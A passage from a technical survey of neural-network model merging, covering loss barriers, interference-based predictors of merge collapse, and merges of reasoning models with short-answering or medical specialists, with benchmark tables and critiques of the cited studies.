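Networks overcome this weakness by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When the researchers kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a Clock network with three. The researchers could also identify the algorithm from the score a network gave the correct answer, which depended strongly on the distance between the two inputs in the Pizza network but not in the Clock network.

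Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how abstractly the algorithm is described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks, despite their lower-level differences, both approximate one method based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Two models could therefore share an abstract strategy and still have weights that do not average well. The Clock and Pizza results do not settle whether this happens, because Zhong and colleagues compared how the networks computed their answers and did not average their weights.

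### Why training stays in one region

Even if low-loss paths connect most solutions, a model in training usually stays near the solution it has reached instead of drifting along a path to a different strategy. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) propose in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that training noise keeps it there.

Each training step uses a small batch of examples, so its direction is partly random. Imagine a ball shaken about on the floor of a valley whose floor is level but whose sides become steeper further along. The steeper sides leave less room to move, so the shaking tends to push the ball back to the wider part. In a simple model of this effect, the push behaves like a hill whose height is proportional to

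T × log(steepness)

where T is the amount of noise. Without noise there is no push.

The researchers tested this on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They found curved paths of low loss between separately trained networks, and the loss rose more sharply around points in the middle of a path than around points near the ends. When they started training partway along a path and kept the network on that path, it moved to the nearer end. It moved faster with smaller batches and larger steps, both of which add noise. Near one end, it even moved towards slightly higher loss.

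Another experiment used pairs of networks that shared their first few passes through the data. As the shared training became longer, the barrier in the loss disappeared before the barrier due to noise did. Two models can therefore be safe to average even while training still keeps each in its own region. This could help explain why the text classifiers settled into groups, but the experiments used only image networks.

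The training method can also affect which solution a model reaches. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) constructs narrow networks for which two optimisers reach solutions separated by a barrier.

### Barriers between large language models

Li and Shen measured barriers between pairs of separately pretrained language models. They then rearranged the weights without changing each model's own output, and adjusted the rearrangement to reduce the blends' loss. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

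| Pair | Original models | Plain average | Average after alignment | Barrier before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1B | 17.7 and 17.6 | 1,760 | 22.3 | 4.60 → 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9B | 13.4 and 13.0 | 558 | 15.7 | 3.74 → 0.18 |
| HF, 1.8B | 15.7 and 15.0 | 27,900 | 26.7 | 7.50 → 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7B | 10.8 and 11.5 | 30,600 | 51.8 | 8.10 → 1.53 |

Most of each barrier therefore came from how the weights were arranged, not from a basic conflict between what the models had learned. The remaining barrier could reflect different mechanisms in the two models, or just an incomplete search for the best arrangement. Reordering heads and units and rotating weights to make the two models as similar as possible hardly helped, leaving the barrier at 4.75 for the 1-billion-weight Pythia pair. The large gains came from training the alignment to lower the loss of the blended models.

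An averaged model could lose abilities even when the barrier on ordinary text was low. The next table gives accuracy for the 1-billion-weight Pythia pair on three multiple-choice tests.

| Test | Original | Plain average | After alignment | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 83.9% | 35.5% | 64.4% | 25% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 56.7% | 29.1% | 37.2% | 25% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 71.0% | 54.4% | 56.4% | 50% |

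The aligned average lost about 20 points on SciQ and ARC-Easy and scored close to chance on PIQA. One reason may be that the alignment was trained on WikiText too. After alignment, a blend with 90% of its weights from one Pythia model had a perplexity of 13.0, better than the 17.6 of each original model. The blends had probably adapted to that kind of text, so the barrier on other text could be higher.

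Specialists from one base start much closer together. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with up to 4 billion weights for mathematics, programming and three other tasks. They trained only a small set of added weights and saved each specialist at several stages of training. The average barrier between pairs grew with training but stayed below 0.35, even after five times as many steps as it took to reach the lowest error on held-out examples.

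Kozodoi and colleagues call this barrier moderate, but a 0.35 rise in loss is not negligible. It multiplies perplexity by about 1.4 if they measured loss in the usual natural-logarithm units. Over the same period, the accuracy of a plain average of all five specialists fell by 14 to 23 points. A method that removes small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts did better with specialists trained past their individual best. The researchers conclude that the specialists stayed in one region and that interference between their weight changes caused the losses.

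Barriers between pairs also can't fully predict how well a merge of five models will perform, because the average of all five does not lie on the line between any two. Juneja and colleagues found that the loss can be higher in the middle of a triangle of models than along its edges.

### Whether strategy explains failed merges of reasoning models

The clearest test so far suggests that a difference in strategy between two models does not by itself make their average bad. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) blended a Qwen3 model that writes long traces with a version that answers more directly in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*. The two work through problems in very different ways, yet their equal average scored 85.3% across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 78.4% for the direct model and 88.2% for the long-trace model.

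Results were less even for a pair from the DeepSeek family, the 7-billion-weight Qwen student and the mathematics model it came from. Their equal average scored 57.6% overall, between the originals' 34.6% and 67.3%. On AIME 2024 it scored 20.0%, no better than the weaker model, while the student scored 43.3%. The test has only 30 problems, so this is weak evidence that the average failed on hard questions.

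Yang and colleagues conclude that the Qwen3 pair has linear mode connectivity, partly because the cosine similarity of the two models' weights exceeds 0.99 in every layer. But cosine similarity measures the angle between two sets of weights, not the loss of the blends between them. At a similarity of 0.99, two sets of equal length are about 14% of that length apart. The smooth rise in accuracy is better evidence, but blends can also change abruptly. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) reports that a blend of two Qwen3 models with 30 billion weights made most of its gain on AIME 2024 as the share of the long-trace model rose from 60% to 63%.

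Some language model merges fail in a way that fits an explanation based on strategy. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, found that certain combinations of tasks led to large performance losses under every merging method they tried. These failures correlated strongly with incompatible internal representations and hardly at all with conflicts between individual weights. Different strategies might cause the incompatibility, but so might the tasks themselves, and a correlation cannot separate the two.

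The idea that different strategies cause reasoning models to average badly is therefore inferred from results on BERT classifiers and small image networks. None of these studies started with two equally accurate reasoning models from the same base, changed only how one of them solved problems, and measured the effect on their average. In the closest result, Zhou and Li recovered some of the lost solutions by blending a model trained by reinforcement learning with an earlier checkpoint.

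## What predicts that a merge will fail

Finding out what a merged model has lost can take many tests, so researchers have looked for warning signs that a developer can measure in the specialist models before merging them. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee and colleagues predict failure from disagreement between the specialists' weight changes. As mentioned above, Cao and colleagues instead link failure to incompatible internal representations.

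### Interference at a single weight

Interference measures how much of the specialists' weight changes averaging removes. Suppose one weight rose by 0.04 in one specialist and fell by 0.02 in another. The average change is 0.01. If the power of a change is its square, then

mean power = (0.04² + 0.02²) ÷ 2 = 0.001

signal = 0.01² = 0.0001

interference = 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009

so averaging removes 90% of the power at this weight. Interference is also the variance of the changes, since each lies 0.03 from their average and 0.03² = 0.0009. The same identity holds for any number of specialists.

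With two specialists, the interference at each weight is a quarter of the squared difference between their changes, here 0.06² ÷ 4. The total over all weights is d² ÷ 4, where d is the distance between the two models. The limit on the loss barrier, M × d² ÷ 8, is therefore M × total interference ÷ 2. This is one reason to expect interference to matter.

Lee and colleagues divide interference into two parts. Cancellation comes from changes with opposite signs. With K specialists it is

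cancellation = (2 ÷ K) × m²

where m is the smaller of the total upward change and the total downward change, and the result cannot exceed the interference. Dispersion is the rest. It includes changes that one specialist made to a weight the others left alone, which may hold useful knowledge.

| Changes in two specialists | Average | Interference | Cancellation | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
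| +0.04 and +0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.04 and 0 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| +0.04 and −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |
| +0.04 and −0.04 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0 |

Two specialists that make the same change have no interference, however large the change is.

### A score computed before merging

To turn interference into a prediction, Lee and colleagues assume that each specialist's change consists of a shared useful part and independent random noise. Averaging K specialists divides the variance of the noise by K, and the multiplier c then scales what is left. With interference standing in for the variance of the noise, the score is

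score = c × √(average interference ÷ K)

This takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor for a model with 7 billion weights. By default, the researchers merged only the MLP weights and kept the base model's attention heads, so the score covers only the MLPs.

The score was tested on 22 merges of two to eight specialists from four model families. A merge counted as destructive if its average over six benchmarks fell more than 10 points below the base model's, or if its perplexity exceeded 100. Seven merges were destructive. The other 15 scored no more than about a point below the base model, and some scored higher. A threshold of 0.0019 on the score flagged five of the seven destructive merges and none of the others.

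The researchers chose this threshold after seeing the first nine merges. They then predicted the outcomes of 14 more before testing them, and 12 predictions were correct. All three merges they expected to be destructive were, but so were two of the 11 they expected to be harmless. Predicting "harmless" every time would have been correct for nine of the 14, so the score did better than that, but on a small sample.

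All seven destructive merges used Qwen2.5 base models. Four of the five flagged merges combined Qwen's programming specialist with a mathematics or reasoning model, including one of DeepSeek's student models. The results therefore show little about how well the score would detect a destructive merge in another model family.

The fifth flagged merge came from an experiment that followed two specialists through training. The researchers trained one 1.5-billion-weight model on Japanese web text and a copy of the same base model on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the score was 0.0007, and the merged model averaged 55.4% against the base model's 56.1%. Another billion tokens at five times the learning rate raised the score to 0.0052, and the merged model fell to 35.8%. Meanwhile, perplexity fell from 16.7 to 12.2 for the Japanese specialist and from 7.2 to 7.0 for the biomedical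 one, so testing each specialist on its own kind of text would have shown improvement and missed the problem with merging them.

### What the average hid in a mathematics and programming merge

The merge that Lee and colleagues studied in most detail combines the mathematics and programming specialists of the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5. "Plain average" in the table means the average change multiplied by their default c of 0.5. The last column shows a merge repaired with their method, PRISM.

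| Test | Base | Mathematics | Programming | Plain average | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.8% | 84.4% | 81.8% | 22.0% | 81.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 51.4% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 74.3% | 60.2% | 69.5% | 55.7% | 74.3% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 55.6% | 47.9% | 49.8% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 67.0% | 58.8% | 66.4% | 55.4% | 67.4% |
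| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 77.0% | 68.4% | 72.0% | 66.6% | 77.0% |
| Average of these six | 68.0% | 61.5% | 64.8% | 49.5% | 67.8% |
| MATH-500 | 38.2% | 53.6% | 41.4% | 5.8% | 30.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 56.7% | 34.1% | 59.8% | 13.4% | 51.2% |
| MBPP (programming) | 63.8% | 56.2% | 68.4% | 27.4% | 62.8% |

The plain average scored 47.0% on ARC-Challenge, within the margin of error of the specialists' scores of about 49%, but on GSM8K it fell from above 80% to 22%. Across the five multiple-choice tests (all of the first six except GSM8K), it averaged 54.9%, two points below the mathematics specialist's 56.9%. As in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, a developer who used only multiple-choice questions would have missed most of the damage, because it appears mainly in written solutions.

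A weaker merge, with c = 0.3, comes closer to a hidden loss. Its six-test average of 63.4% was between the two specialists' averages, but it lost much of what each did best. It scored 29.0% on MATH-500, well below both specialists, and 33.5% on HumanEval, about as low as the mathematics specialist.

### A repair that returns to the base model

PRISM averages the weight changes and then shrinks them. It computes a threshold for each layer,

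threshold = √(average interference × 2 log n)

where n is the number of weights merged in the layer. Averaged changes smaller than the threshold become zero, and larger ones shrink by the threshold. For the 7-billion-weight model, the threshold is about 6.2 times the square root of the layer's interference. If the weight in the first example were typical of its layer, the threshold would be about 0.19, and the average change of 0.01 would disappear.

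Almost every change disappears this way, so PRISM lowers the threshold until a minimum of 0.1% of the weights in each matrix keep some change. This minimum applied in every layer of the mathematics and programming merge, so doubling or tripling the threshold gave exactly the same model. Interference therefore had little effect on how strongly PRISM shrank this merge, although Lee and colleagues present it as what determines the repair.

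The repaired merge averaged 67.8% on the six tests, higher than either specialist but slightly below the base model's 68.0%. The repair undid nearly all of the specialists' training, leaving an overall change from the base model only 2.2% as large as the plain average's. This raised the score because both specialists had become worse than the base model at most of these tests.

On MATH-500, the repaired merge scored 30.2%, eight points below the base model's 38.2% and further below the mathematics specialist's 53.6%. It also scored below the base model on both programming tests in the table.

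With a different programming prompt and scoring method, the repaired merge beat the base model by 1.2 to 3.1 points on four tests, which is the best evidence that the surviving weight changes were useful. But when the researchers shrank all the weight changes in the plain average equally, to match the overall size of PRISM's, the model stayed within about half a point of the base on all four programming tests and the six-test average. Keeping the overall change small was therefore enough to avoid collapse, and PRISM's choice of which weights to keep added at most a few points.

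### Large changes matter more than conflicting signs

Interference is an imperfect warning sign, since the score missed two destructive merges. One combined Qwen's mathematics specialist with a finance model and fell from 68.1% to 37.0%. The other combined the programming specialist with its instruction-tuned version and fell to 39.3%. PRISM did not help, because it leaves the plain average unchanged when cancellation makes up less than a tenth of the interference, as it did in both merges.

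The second failure is especially hard to attribute to disagreement, because its two programming models had changed in similar ways and their score was 0.00019, about a tenth of the threshold. With c = 0.5, the merged MLP weights lie roughly halfway between the base model's and the programming model's. Both of those models work, so the cause may be a loss barrier between them or the combination of altered MLPs with the base model's attention heads, either of which could occur without interference.

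Lee and colleagues also tried replacing interference in the score with mean power or with signal. Both alternatives separated the destructive merges from the harmless ones in all 22 cases, and for each, the lowest value among destructive merges was more than 20 times the highest among harmless ones. The size of the specialists' changes thus predicted failure better than the size of the part on which they disagreed, and even the size of the part on which they agreed was enough. The researchers already knew the outcomes of these merges, so the alternatives still need to be tested on new ones.

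Many merging methods try to resolve sign conflict, where one specialist raises a weight and another lowers it. TIES, for example, drops small changes, chooses the dominant sign for each weight and discards changes with the other sign. In these 22 merges, more sign conflict went with less damage. When each destructive merge was compared with each harmless one, the destructive merge had the larger share of cancellation in only 25% of pairs, compared with 50% for an uninformative measure.

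Counting sign conflicts ignores the size of the changes. Changes of +0.0004 and −0.0002 count as a conflict just as +0.04 and −0.02 do, but their interference is 10,000 times smaller. The researchers merged specialists that they had trained in the same way. As the number of specialists rose from two to eight, the share of cancellation rose from 0.34 to 0.70, but every merge stayed within a point of the base model.

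### Differences in hidden states

A network's hidden state is the list of numbers it computes for an input at a given layer. Cao and colleagues measured how far apart two specialists' hidden states were in the final layer. They used 40 inputs, five from each of eight language tasks, and converted the distances to similarity scores ranging from 0 for the most distant pair of specialists to 1 for the closest.

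The specialists were Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion weights, each trained on one task from GLUE, a collection of short language tests that includes MNLI, QQP and CoLA. The researchers merged all 28 possible pairs and calculated

merging loss = (merged model's accuracy ÷ specialist's accuracy) − 1

on each specialist's own task. For plain averages, the correlation between hidden-state similarity and merging loss had a p-value of 0.001, meaning that a correlation this strong would rarely arise by chance. Four measures of conflict between weights had p-values from 0.098 to 0.460, so none was statistically significant.

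Cao and colleagues report p-values but not the strength of the correlations. With 28 pairs and a standard two-sided test, the p-value of 0.001 for hidden states corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59, and the 0.098 for weight conflict to about 0.32. Hidden states were probably the better predictor, but the results do not rule out a moderate link with weight conflict. Each specialist also appears in seven of the pairs, so the evidence is weaker than 28 pairs with no shared specialists would give.

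The researchers also merged all eight specialists at once. They gave each a difficulty score of 1 divided by the average similarity between its hidden states and those of the other seven. The specialist for WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to, had a difficulty score of 4.89 and lost 48% of its accuracy in the plain average. The QQP specialist had a score of 2.51 and lost 26%. The other six had scores between 1.47 and 1.78 and lost 2% to 16%. The two specialists with the highest scores lost the most accuracy, but with only eight specialists, these two largely determine the correlation between score and loss.

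Merging may lower accuracy on some tasks without erasing what the model learned. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, averaging cut accuracy on WNLI from 84.5% to 12.7%. WNLI has two possible answers, so a model that had lost the ability to do the task should still score about 50% by guessing. One possibility is that the merged model still distinguished the cases but used another task's labels for them. Cao and colleagues do not examine the wrong answers.

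Some merging methods did much more damage than others, although the paper concludes that the method hardly matters. For specialists built from the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the average loss was 22% with plain averaging and 66% with DARE, which drops weight changes at random and enlarges the rest.

### The direction of the theoretical bound

Cao and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem about how close one merged model's hidden states can be to those of all its specialists. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two specialists, and let the distortion be the squared distance from the merged model to the specialist farthest from it. Their introduction states that no merge by weighted averaging can have a distortion below

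Δ² × d ÷ (2(d + 1))

where d is the number of values in the hidden state. For the thousands of values in a language model, this is almost Δ² ÷ 2.

The case of two specialists shows that this cannot be a lower limit. The point halfway between them is Δ ÷ 2 from each, so its distortion is Δ² ÷ 4 in any number of dimensions. No point does better, because any point closer than Δ ÷ 2 to one specialist is farther than Δ ÷ 2 from the other.

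The theorem and its proof state the bound in the opposite direction from the introduction. They use a result that Heinrich Jung published in 1901, which says that if the largest distance between any two points in a set is Δ, the set fits inside a ball whose squared radius is at most the expression above. The expression is therefore an upper bound on the distortion of the best merge, and Δ² ÷ 4 is the lower bound. The two bounds are equal in one dimension. In two dimensions the upper bound is Δ² ÷ 3, which is reached by three specialists at the corners of an equilateral triangle.

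The ceiling is lower still when there are few specialists, because N points span at most N − 1 dimensions and d can be replaced by N − 1 whenever that is smaller. The best merge of eight specialists therefore has a distortion between 0.25 and about 0.44 times Δ², however large the hidden state is. Cao and colleagues offer a practical test that calls a merge possible only if the ceiling is within a chosen budget. That test would reject some merges that meet the budget, such as a merge of two specialists with a budget of 0.3 × Δ².

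Even in the right direction, the theorem does not explain collapse. It assumes that averaging weights also averages hidden states, which the absence of a loss barrier does not guarantee. It also assumes that every blend of the specialists has a low loss, which excludes the failures it is meant to explain. These problems do not affect the experimental link between hidden states and merging loss, which does not depend on the theorem.

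### Why the two studies disagree

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that measures of conflict between weight changes are poor predictors of failure when they ignore the size of the changes. All four of Cao and colleagues' weight measures are ratios or angles, which stay the same if every weight change doubles, and Lee and colleagues' measures of direction and sign also failed to give a useful warning. Lee and colleagues' score does depend on size, and doubles when every change doubles. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the size of the changes predicts failure.

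Size may also have varied too little among their specialists to be useful. They trained the GLUE specialists themselves, using one base model and similar classification tasks. Lee and colleagues mostly used public models with very different amounts of training, and the scores of their two-specialist merges differed by a factor of more than 2,000.

The studies also define failure differently. Lee and colleagues compare a merge with the base model on general tests, while Cao and colleagues compare it with each specialist on its own task. A merge that keeps nothing from its specialists can therefore be harmless by the first definition and a collapse by the second. PRISM's 30.2% on MATH-500 would count as a 44% loss relative to the mathematics specialist. Large changes may therefore predict when a merge damages the base model's general abilities, while hidden states may predict which specialist's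 skill disappears. To test this, researchers would need to measure both on the same merges.

### What the base model already knew

Hidden states could also predict failure because they reflect how much a specialist had to learn. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found that a skill survived merging better when the base model had already partly learned it. Their specialists, like some of Cao and colleagues', came from Lots-of-LoRAs, a collection of small sets of added weights for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model. For each of 81 tasks that a specialist solved almost perfectly, they repeatedly merged that specialist with randomly chosen others and averaged the merged models' accuracy.

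Part of this link is built into the measure. If the base model already solves 90% of a task, a merge that returns to the base model also scores about 90%. A second experiment avoids this problem by using only facts that a 3-billion-weight Llama model initially got wrong. The researchers trained a separate set of added weights for each fact. Corrections survived merging more often when the base model had given the right answer nearly the same probability as its first choice. Averaging weakens each correction, but a weakened correction can still be enough if the original error was small.

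The size of the weight changes did not rise or fall steadily with task survival in either experiment. But in the Mistral experiment, the group of tasks that survived worst had changes averaging 1.15, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 for the other groups. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that unusually large changes are a warning sign.

Rahamim and colleagues also found that corrections that survived merging well did so regardless of what they were merged with, and conclude that mergeability depends mainly on the individual specialist. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that it also depends on the partner and the merging method. They computed 28 measures for 190 pairs of image classifiers and combined them to predict how much accuracy each merge would keep. On pairs that included a task left out of the fitting, the average correlation between predictions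 and results ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the merging method and model size.

One measure was the distance between two task vectors. For two specialists, this distance carries the same information as total interference when neither is rescaled. Pairs that were farther apart tended to merge worse under all five methods. A stronger predictor was the difference between the two models' gradients, which show how each model's weights must change to reduce its remaining error. Removing the gradient measures lowered the average correlation by 0.13 to 0.15, while removing the task-vector measures lowered it by only about 0.01. Measures of internal activity helped with one of the two model sizes and made almost no difference with the other.

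## Merging reasoning models with faster or specialised models

Developers merge reasoning models with other models for two main reasons. One is to shorten traces, by using a second model that answers briefly. The other is to add reasoning to a specialist model in a field such as medicine or finance without training it on worked solutions from that field. In both cases, the merged model can keep a good average score while getting worse at the hardest problems.

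### Merging for shorter traces

The developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model, averaged its weights with those of a short-answering model. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the merged model used far fewer tokens and lost little accuracy. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Efficient Long-to-Short LLM Reasoning with Model Merging*, then compared ten methods of merging DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight Qwen student with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the short-answering model it came from.

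The two most successful methods used sample problems to decide how to merge. AIM uses the base model's activations on these problems to identify its important weights, then changes those weights less. The researchers applied it on top of TIES, which resolves sign conflicts. Sens-Merging uses gradients to estimate how much each layer matters to each model. The table shows four of the six benchmarks, the average of all six, and the change in response length relative to the student.

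| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | Average of six | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-answering model | 88.9% | 52.2% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 32.8% | |
| DeepSeek student | 89.3% | 87.4% | 51.0% | 23.3% | 54.5% | |
| Plain average | 81.6% | 78.2% | 37.9% | 26.7% | 48.6% | −35% |
| TIES | 90.6% | 81.8% | 43.0% | 33.3% | 54.8% | −53% |
| TIES with AIM | 90.8% | 83.0% | 46.4% | 26.7% | 55.0% | −55% |
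| Sens-Merging | 91.3% | 83.0% | 45.0% | 36.7% | 56.4% | −50% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that merging can cut response length by up to 55% while preserving or improving performance. For comparison, they trained the student to prefer short answers, which raised its average to 56.7% but cut length by only 15%.

The averages hide a loss on harder problems. All ten merges scored below the student on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, two of the tests where the student was furthest ahead of the short-answering model. Scores on AIME 2024 offset these losses, but that test has only 30 problems. Because each of the six tests counts equally, solving one more AIME problem adds 0.56 points to the average, more than the lead of TIES with AIM over the student. Without AIME, the student averages 60.8%, TIES with AIM 60.7% and Sens-Merging 60.3%.

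A second run of Sens-Merging shows how unstable the AIME scores are. *Activation-Guided Consensus Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a lower average, 55.0%, on the same six tests, mostly because the merged model solved nine AIME problems instead of eleven.

The student's AIME score of 23.3% was also unusually low. DeepSeek measured a pass@1 of 55.5% for the same model. Wu and colleagues cut off reasoning models at about 10,000 tokens, and the student averaged 8,675 tokens per AIME problem, so it probably reached the limit on many of them. The merge with AIM averaged 3,266 tokens and would rarely have reached it. If the student had scored 55.5%, its six-test average would have been 59.9%, higher than every merge's. As with self-distilled models, a short token limit favours a model that finishes sooner and can hide a loss on hard problems.

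### Smaller and larger models

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on three benchmarks with DeepSeek students of other sizes. They merged the 1.5-billion-parameter student with a mathematics model and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter students with general Qwen models.

| Size | Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Student | 76.8% | 69.6% | 20.0% | |
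| 1.5B | Plain average | 26.6% | 12.2% | 0.0% | −15% |
| 1.5B | Sens-Merging | 81.3% | 69.8% | 16.7% | −82% |
| 14B | Student | 91.9% | 89.0% | 50.0% | |
| 14B | TIES | 93.4% | 84.6% | 26.7% | −9% |
| 14B | Sens-Merging | 94.2% | 89.4% | 53.3% | +9% |
| 32B | Student | 95.7% | 89.2% | 60.0% | |
| 32B | Plain average | 93.6% | 89.2% | 66.7% | −7% |
| 32B | TIES | 95.4% | 87.8% | 43.3% | −28% |

At the larger sizes, merges either stayed accurate but saved few tokens, or saved more but lost accuracy on AIME. In one 14-billion-parameter merge, the researchers added only 0.3 of the student's weight change to the base model. This cut output length by 58.6%. The GSM8K score rose by 1.2 points, but MATH-500 fell by 7.2 points and AIME by 30, from 15 solved problems to six. A developer who tested only on GSM8K, which covers school mathematics, would have seen a faster and slightly more accurate model.

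The researchers attribute the difficulty to the gap between the two source models. The general Qwen models score 34 to 53 points below the students on MATH-500 and AIME, so they have little to contribute on hard problems. On GSM8K, where the source models differ by at most 3.5 points, almost every merge worked.

Merging two reasoning models went worse. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student and QwQ-32B both come from Qwen2.5-32B and score about 96% on GSM8K, but a plain average of their weights scored 47.7%. Including the base model in the average raised this to 94.9%. It also made the merged model's change from the base a third smaller, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that large weight changes predict failure. On AIME, however, including the base lowered the score from 50.0% to 40.0%, while the two reasoning models each scored 60.0%.

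### Whether shorter traces still contain corrections

The 1.5-billion-weight Sens-Merging model comes close to showing a hidden loss on MATH-500. Its accuracy was about the same as the student's (69.8% compared with 69.6%), but it wrote only eight reflective responses on the 500 problems, compared with the student's 499. Wu and colleagues counted a response as reflective if it contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "let me verify".

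The merged model may have lost the ability to notice and correct its own errors, or it may have stopped writing checks it did not need. Accuracy on unaltered problems cannot distinguish these explanations. Researchers could distinguish them by running the distraction test that Li and Goyal used on problems that both models solve.

At 7 billion weights, the share of reflective responses on MATH-500 fell from 99.4% to 40.3% with AIM and to 83.6% with Sens-Merging. Wu and colleagues take the remaining reflective responses as evidence that merged models can still criticise and correct themselves, but counting phrases doesn't show whether any correction succeeded. In their tests at 1.5 billion weights, the plain-average model wrote 774 reflective responses on GSM8K and answered 26.6% of the questions correctly, while the Sens-Merging model wrote nine and answered 81.3% correctly. The researchers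 call the plain-average model's checks "false reflections".

They also found that merged models wrote longer responses to harder problems. The source models did too, so this doesn't show that merging made the models better at saving tokens where it is safe to do so.

### Choosing a different share for each layer

The merges above depend on settings that are hard to choose. Wu and colleagues report that changing the student's share by about 0.1 moved the average score by 0.5 to 1 point, and using only 10 or 20 sample problems also moved it by about a point. These shifts are about as large as many of the gains that merging papers report.

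Several newer methods choose a separate share for each layer. In the notation of *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026), the merged weights in layer l are

merged weights = base weights + λ_l × (reasoning model's weights − base weights)

The layer keeps the base model's weights when λ_l = 0 and takes the reasoning model's when λ_l = 1. The methods differ mainly in how they set λ_l. *Activation-Guided Consensus Merging* (ACM) compares the models' internal activity on problems that have both a short and a long solution.

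Xia (2026), in *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs*, feeds the model random tokens instead of sample problems and measures Fisher information, the average squared gradient at each weight. A large value means small changes to the weight strongly affect the model's output. Xia argues that using the same share for every layer works poorly because the output does not change in proportion to the share. This agrees with the abrupt jump in accuracy that *The Thinking Spectrum* found along the line between two Qwen3 models.

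With 7-billion-weight models, Xia's method combined with TIES scored 90.2% on MATH-500, against 84.0% for ACM with TIES. This is also higher than the student's 87.4% in Wu and colleagues' tests, though the two evaluations may have used different settings. With 1.5-billion-weight models, it averaged 47.3% over the benchmarks, about four points more than ACM, and its outputs were 92.6% shorter than the reasoning model's.

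A reduction that large removes most of the long trace. In Wu and colleagues' three tests, the short-answering 1.5-billion-weight model also wrote about 92% less than the student. Xia's merged model is therefore about as brief as an ordinary short-answering model, so the useful comparison is between those two on hard problems.

Even with a separate share for each layer, the merged model uses the same weights for every question. *QA-Merging* (2026) aims to make a merged model reason at length on hard questions and briefly on easy ones. If this works, it would address the main weakness of the 7- and 14-billion-weight merges, which lost accuracy where long reasoning was most useful.

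### Adding reasoning to a specialist

Merges of reasoning models with specialised models have failed more severely. In *RCP-Merging*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight Qwen student with Meditron3, a medical model of the same size. They tested ten existing merging methods and their own on eight benchmarks. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | MedQA | Average of eight |
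|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical specialist | 81.5% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 53.5% | 40.9% |
| Reasoning model | 86.7% | 56.7% | 29.8% | 30.2% | 51.2% |
| Plain average | 46.4% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| TIES | 40.6% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 22.5% | 19.2% |
| Sens-Merging | 79.8% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 46.6% | 39.9% |
| RCP-Merging | 84.3% | 33.3% | 18.4% | 54.1% | 49.4% |

The plain average and the TIES merge did worse than both source models on GSM8K and MedQA and solved no AIME problems. Their output was often unreadable. GPT-4, as judge, labelled 82.3% of the TIES merge's responses as gibberish. When asked about a man with kidney failure after a heart procedure, the TIES merge wrote a list of numbered "endings" that repeated the non-word "Eosinoplus". These failures are not hidden degradation because they are easy to see.

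The losses in the model from the paper's own method are less visible, because its eight-test average was within two points of the reasoning model's and it matched the specialist on MedQA. But it solved 10 AIME problems instead of 17 and lost more than a third of the reasoning model's score on LiveCodeBench. According to the paper's abstract, the method does not significantly harm long reasoning. The judge also labelled 14.3% of the merged model's responses as gibberish. The rate was 0% on PubMedQA and 5.8% on MedQA, so it averaged about 18% on the other six tests if all eight tests count equally.

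*RCP-Merging* also treats longer responses as a sign of stronger reasoning, but its own results contradict this. A model merged with another method, CAT-Merging, produced more than twice as much text as the reasoning model on AIME but solved only three problems.

### How RCP-Merging protects reasoning weights

RCP-Merging starts with the base model, adds the reasoning model's full weight change, and then adds selected parts of the specialist model's weight change. For each weight, it compares the benefit to medical performance with the harm to reasoning.

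To estimate the benefit, the method multiplies the specialist's weight by its gradient on a medical example. This approximates how much the error would change if the weight were set to zero. The harm is

harm = ½ × F × (specialist's weight − reasoning model's weight)²

where F is the average squared gradient of the reasoning model's error on reasoning examples. The formula assumes that the reasoning model's error is lowest at its current weights and rises like the sides of a bowl as a weight moves away. F estimates how steep the bowl is. Moving a weight twice as far does four times the harm.

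The aim is to accept a change only if

benefit > λ × harm

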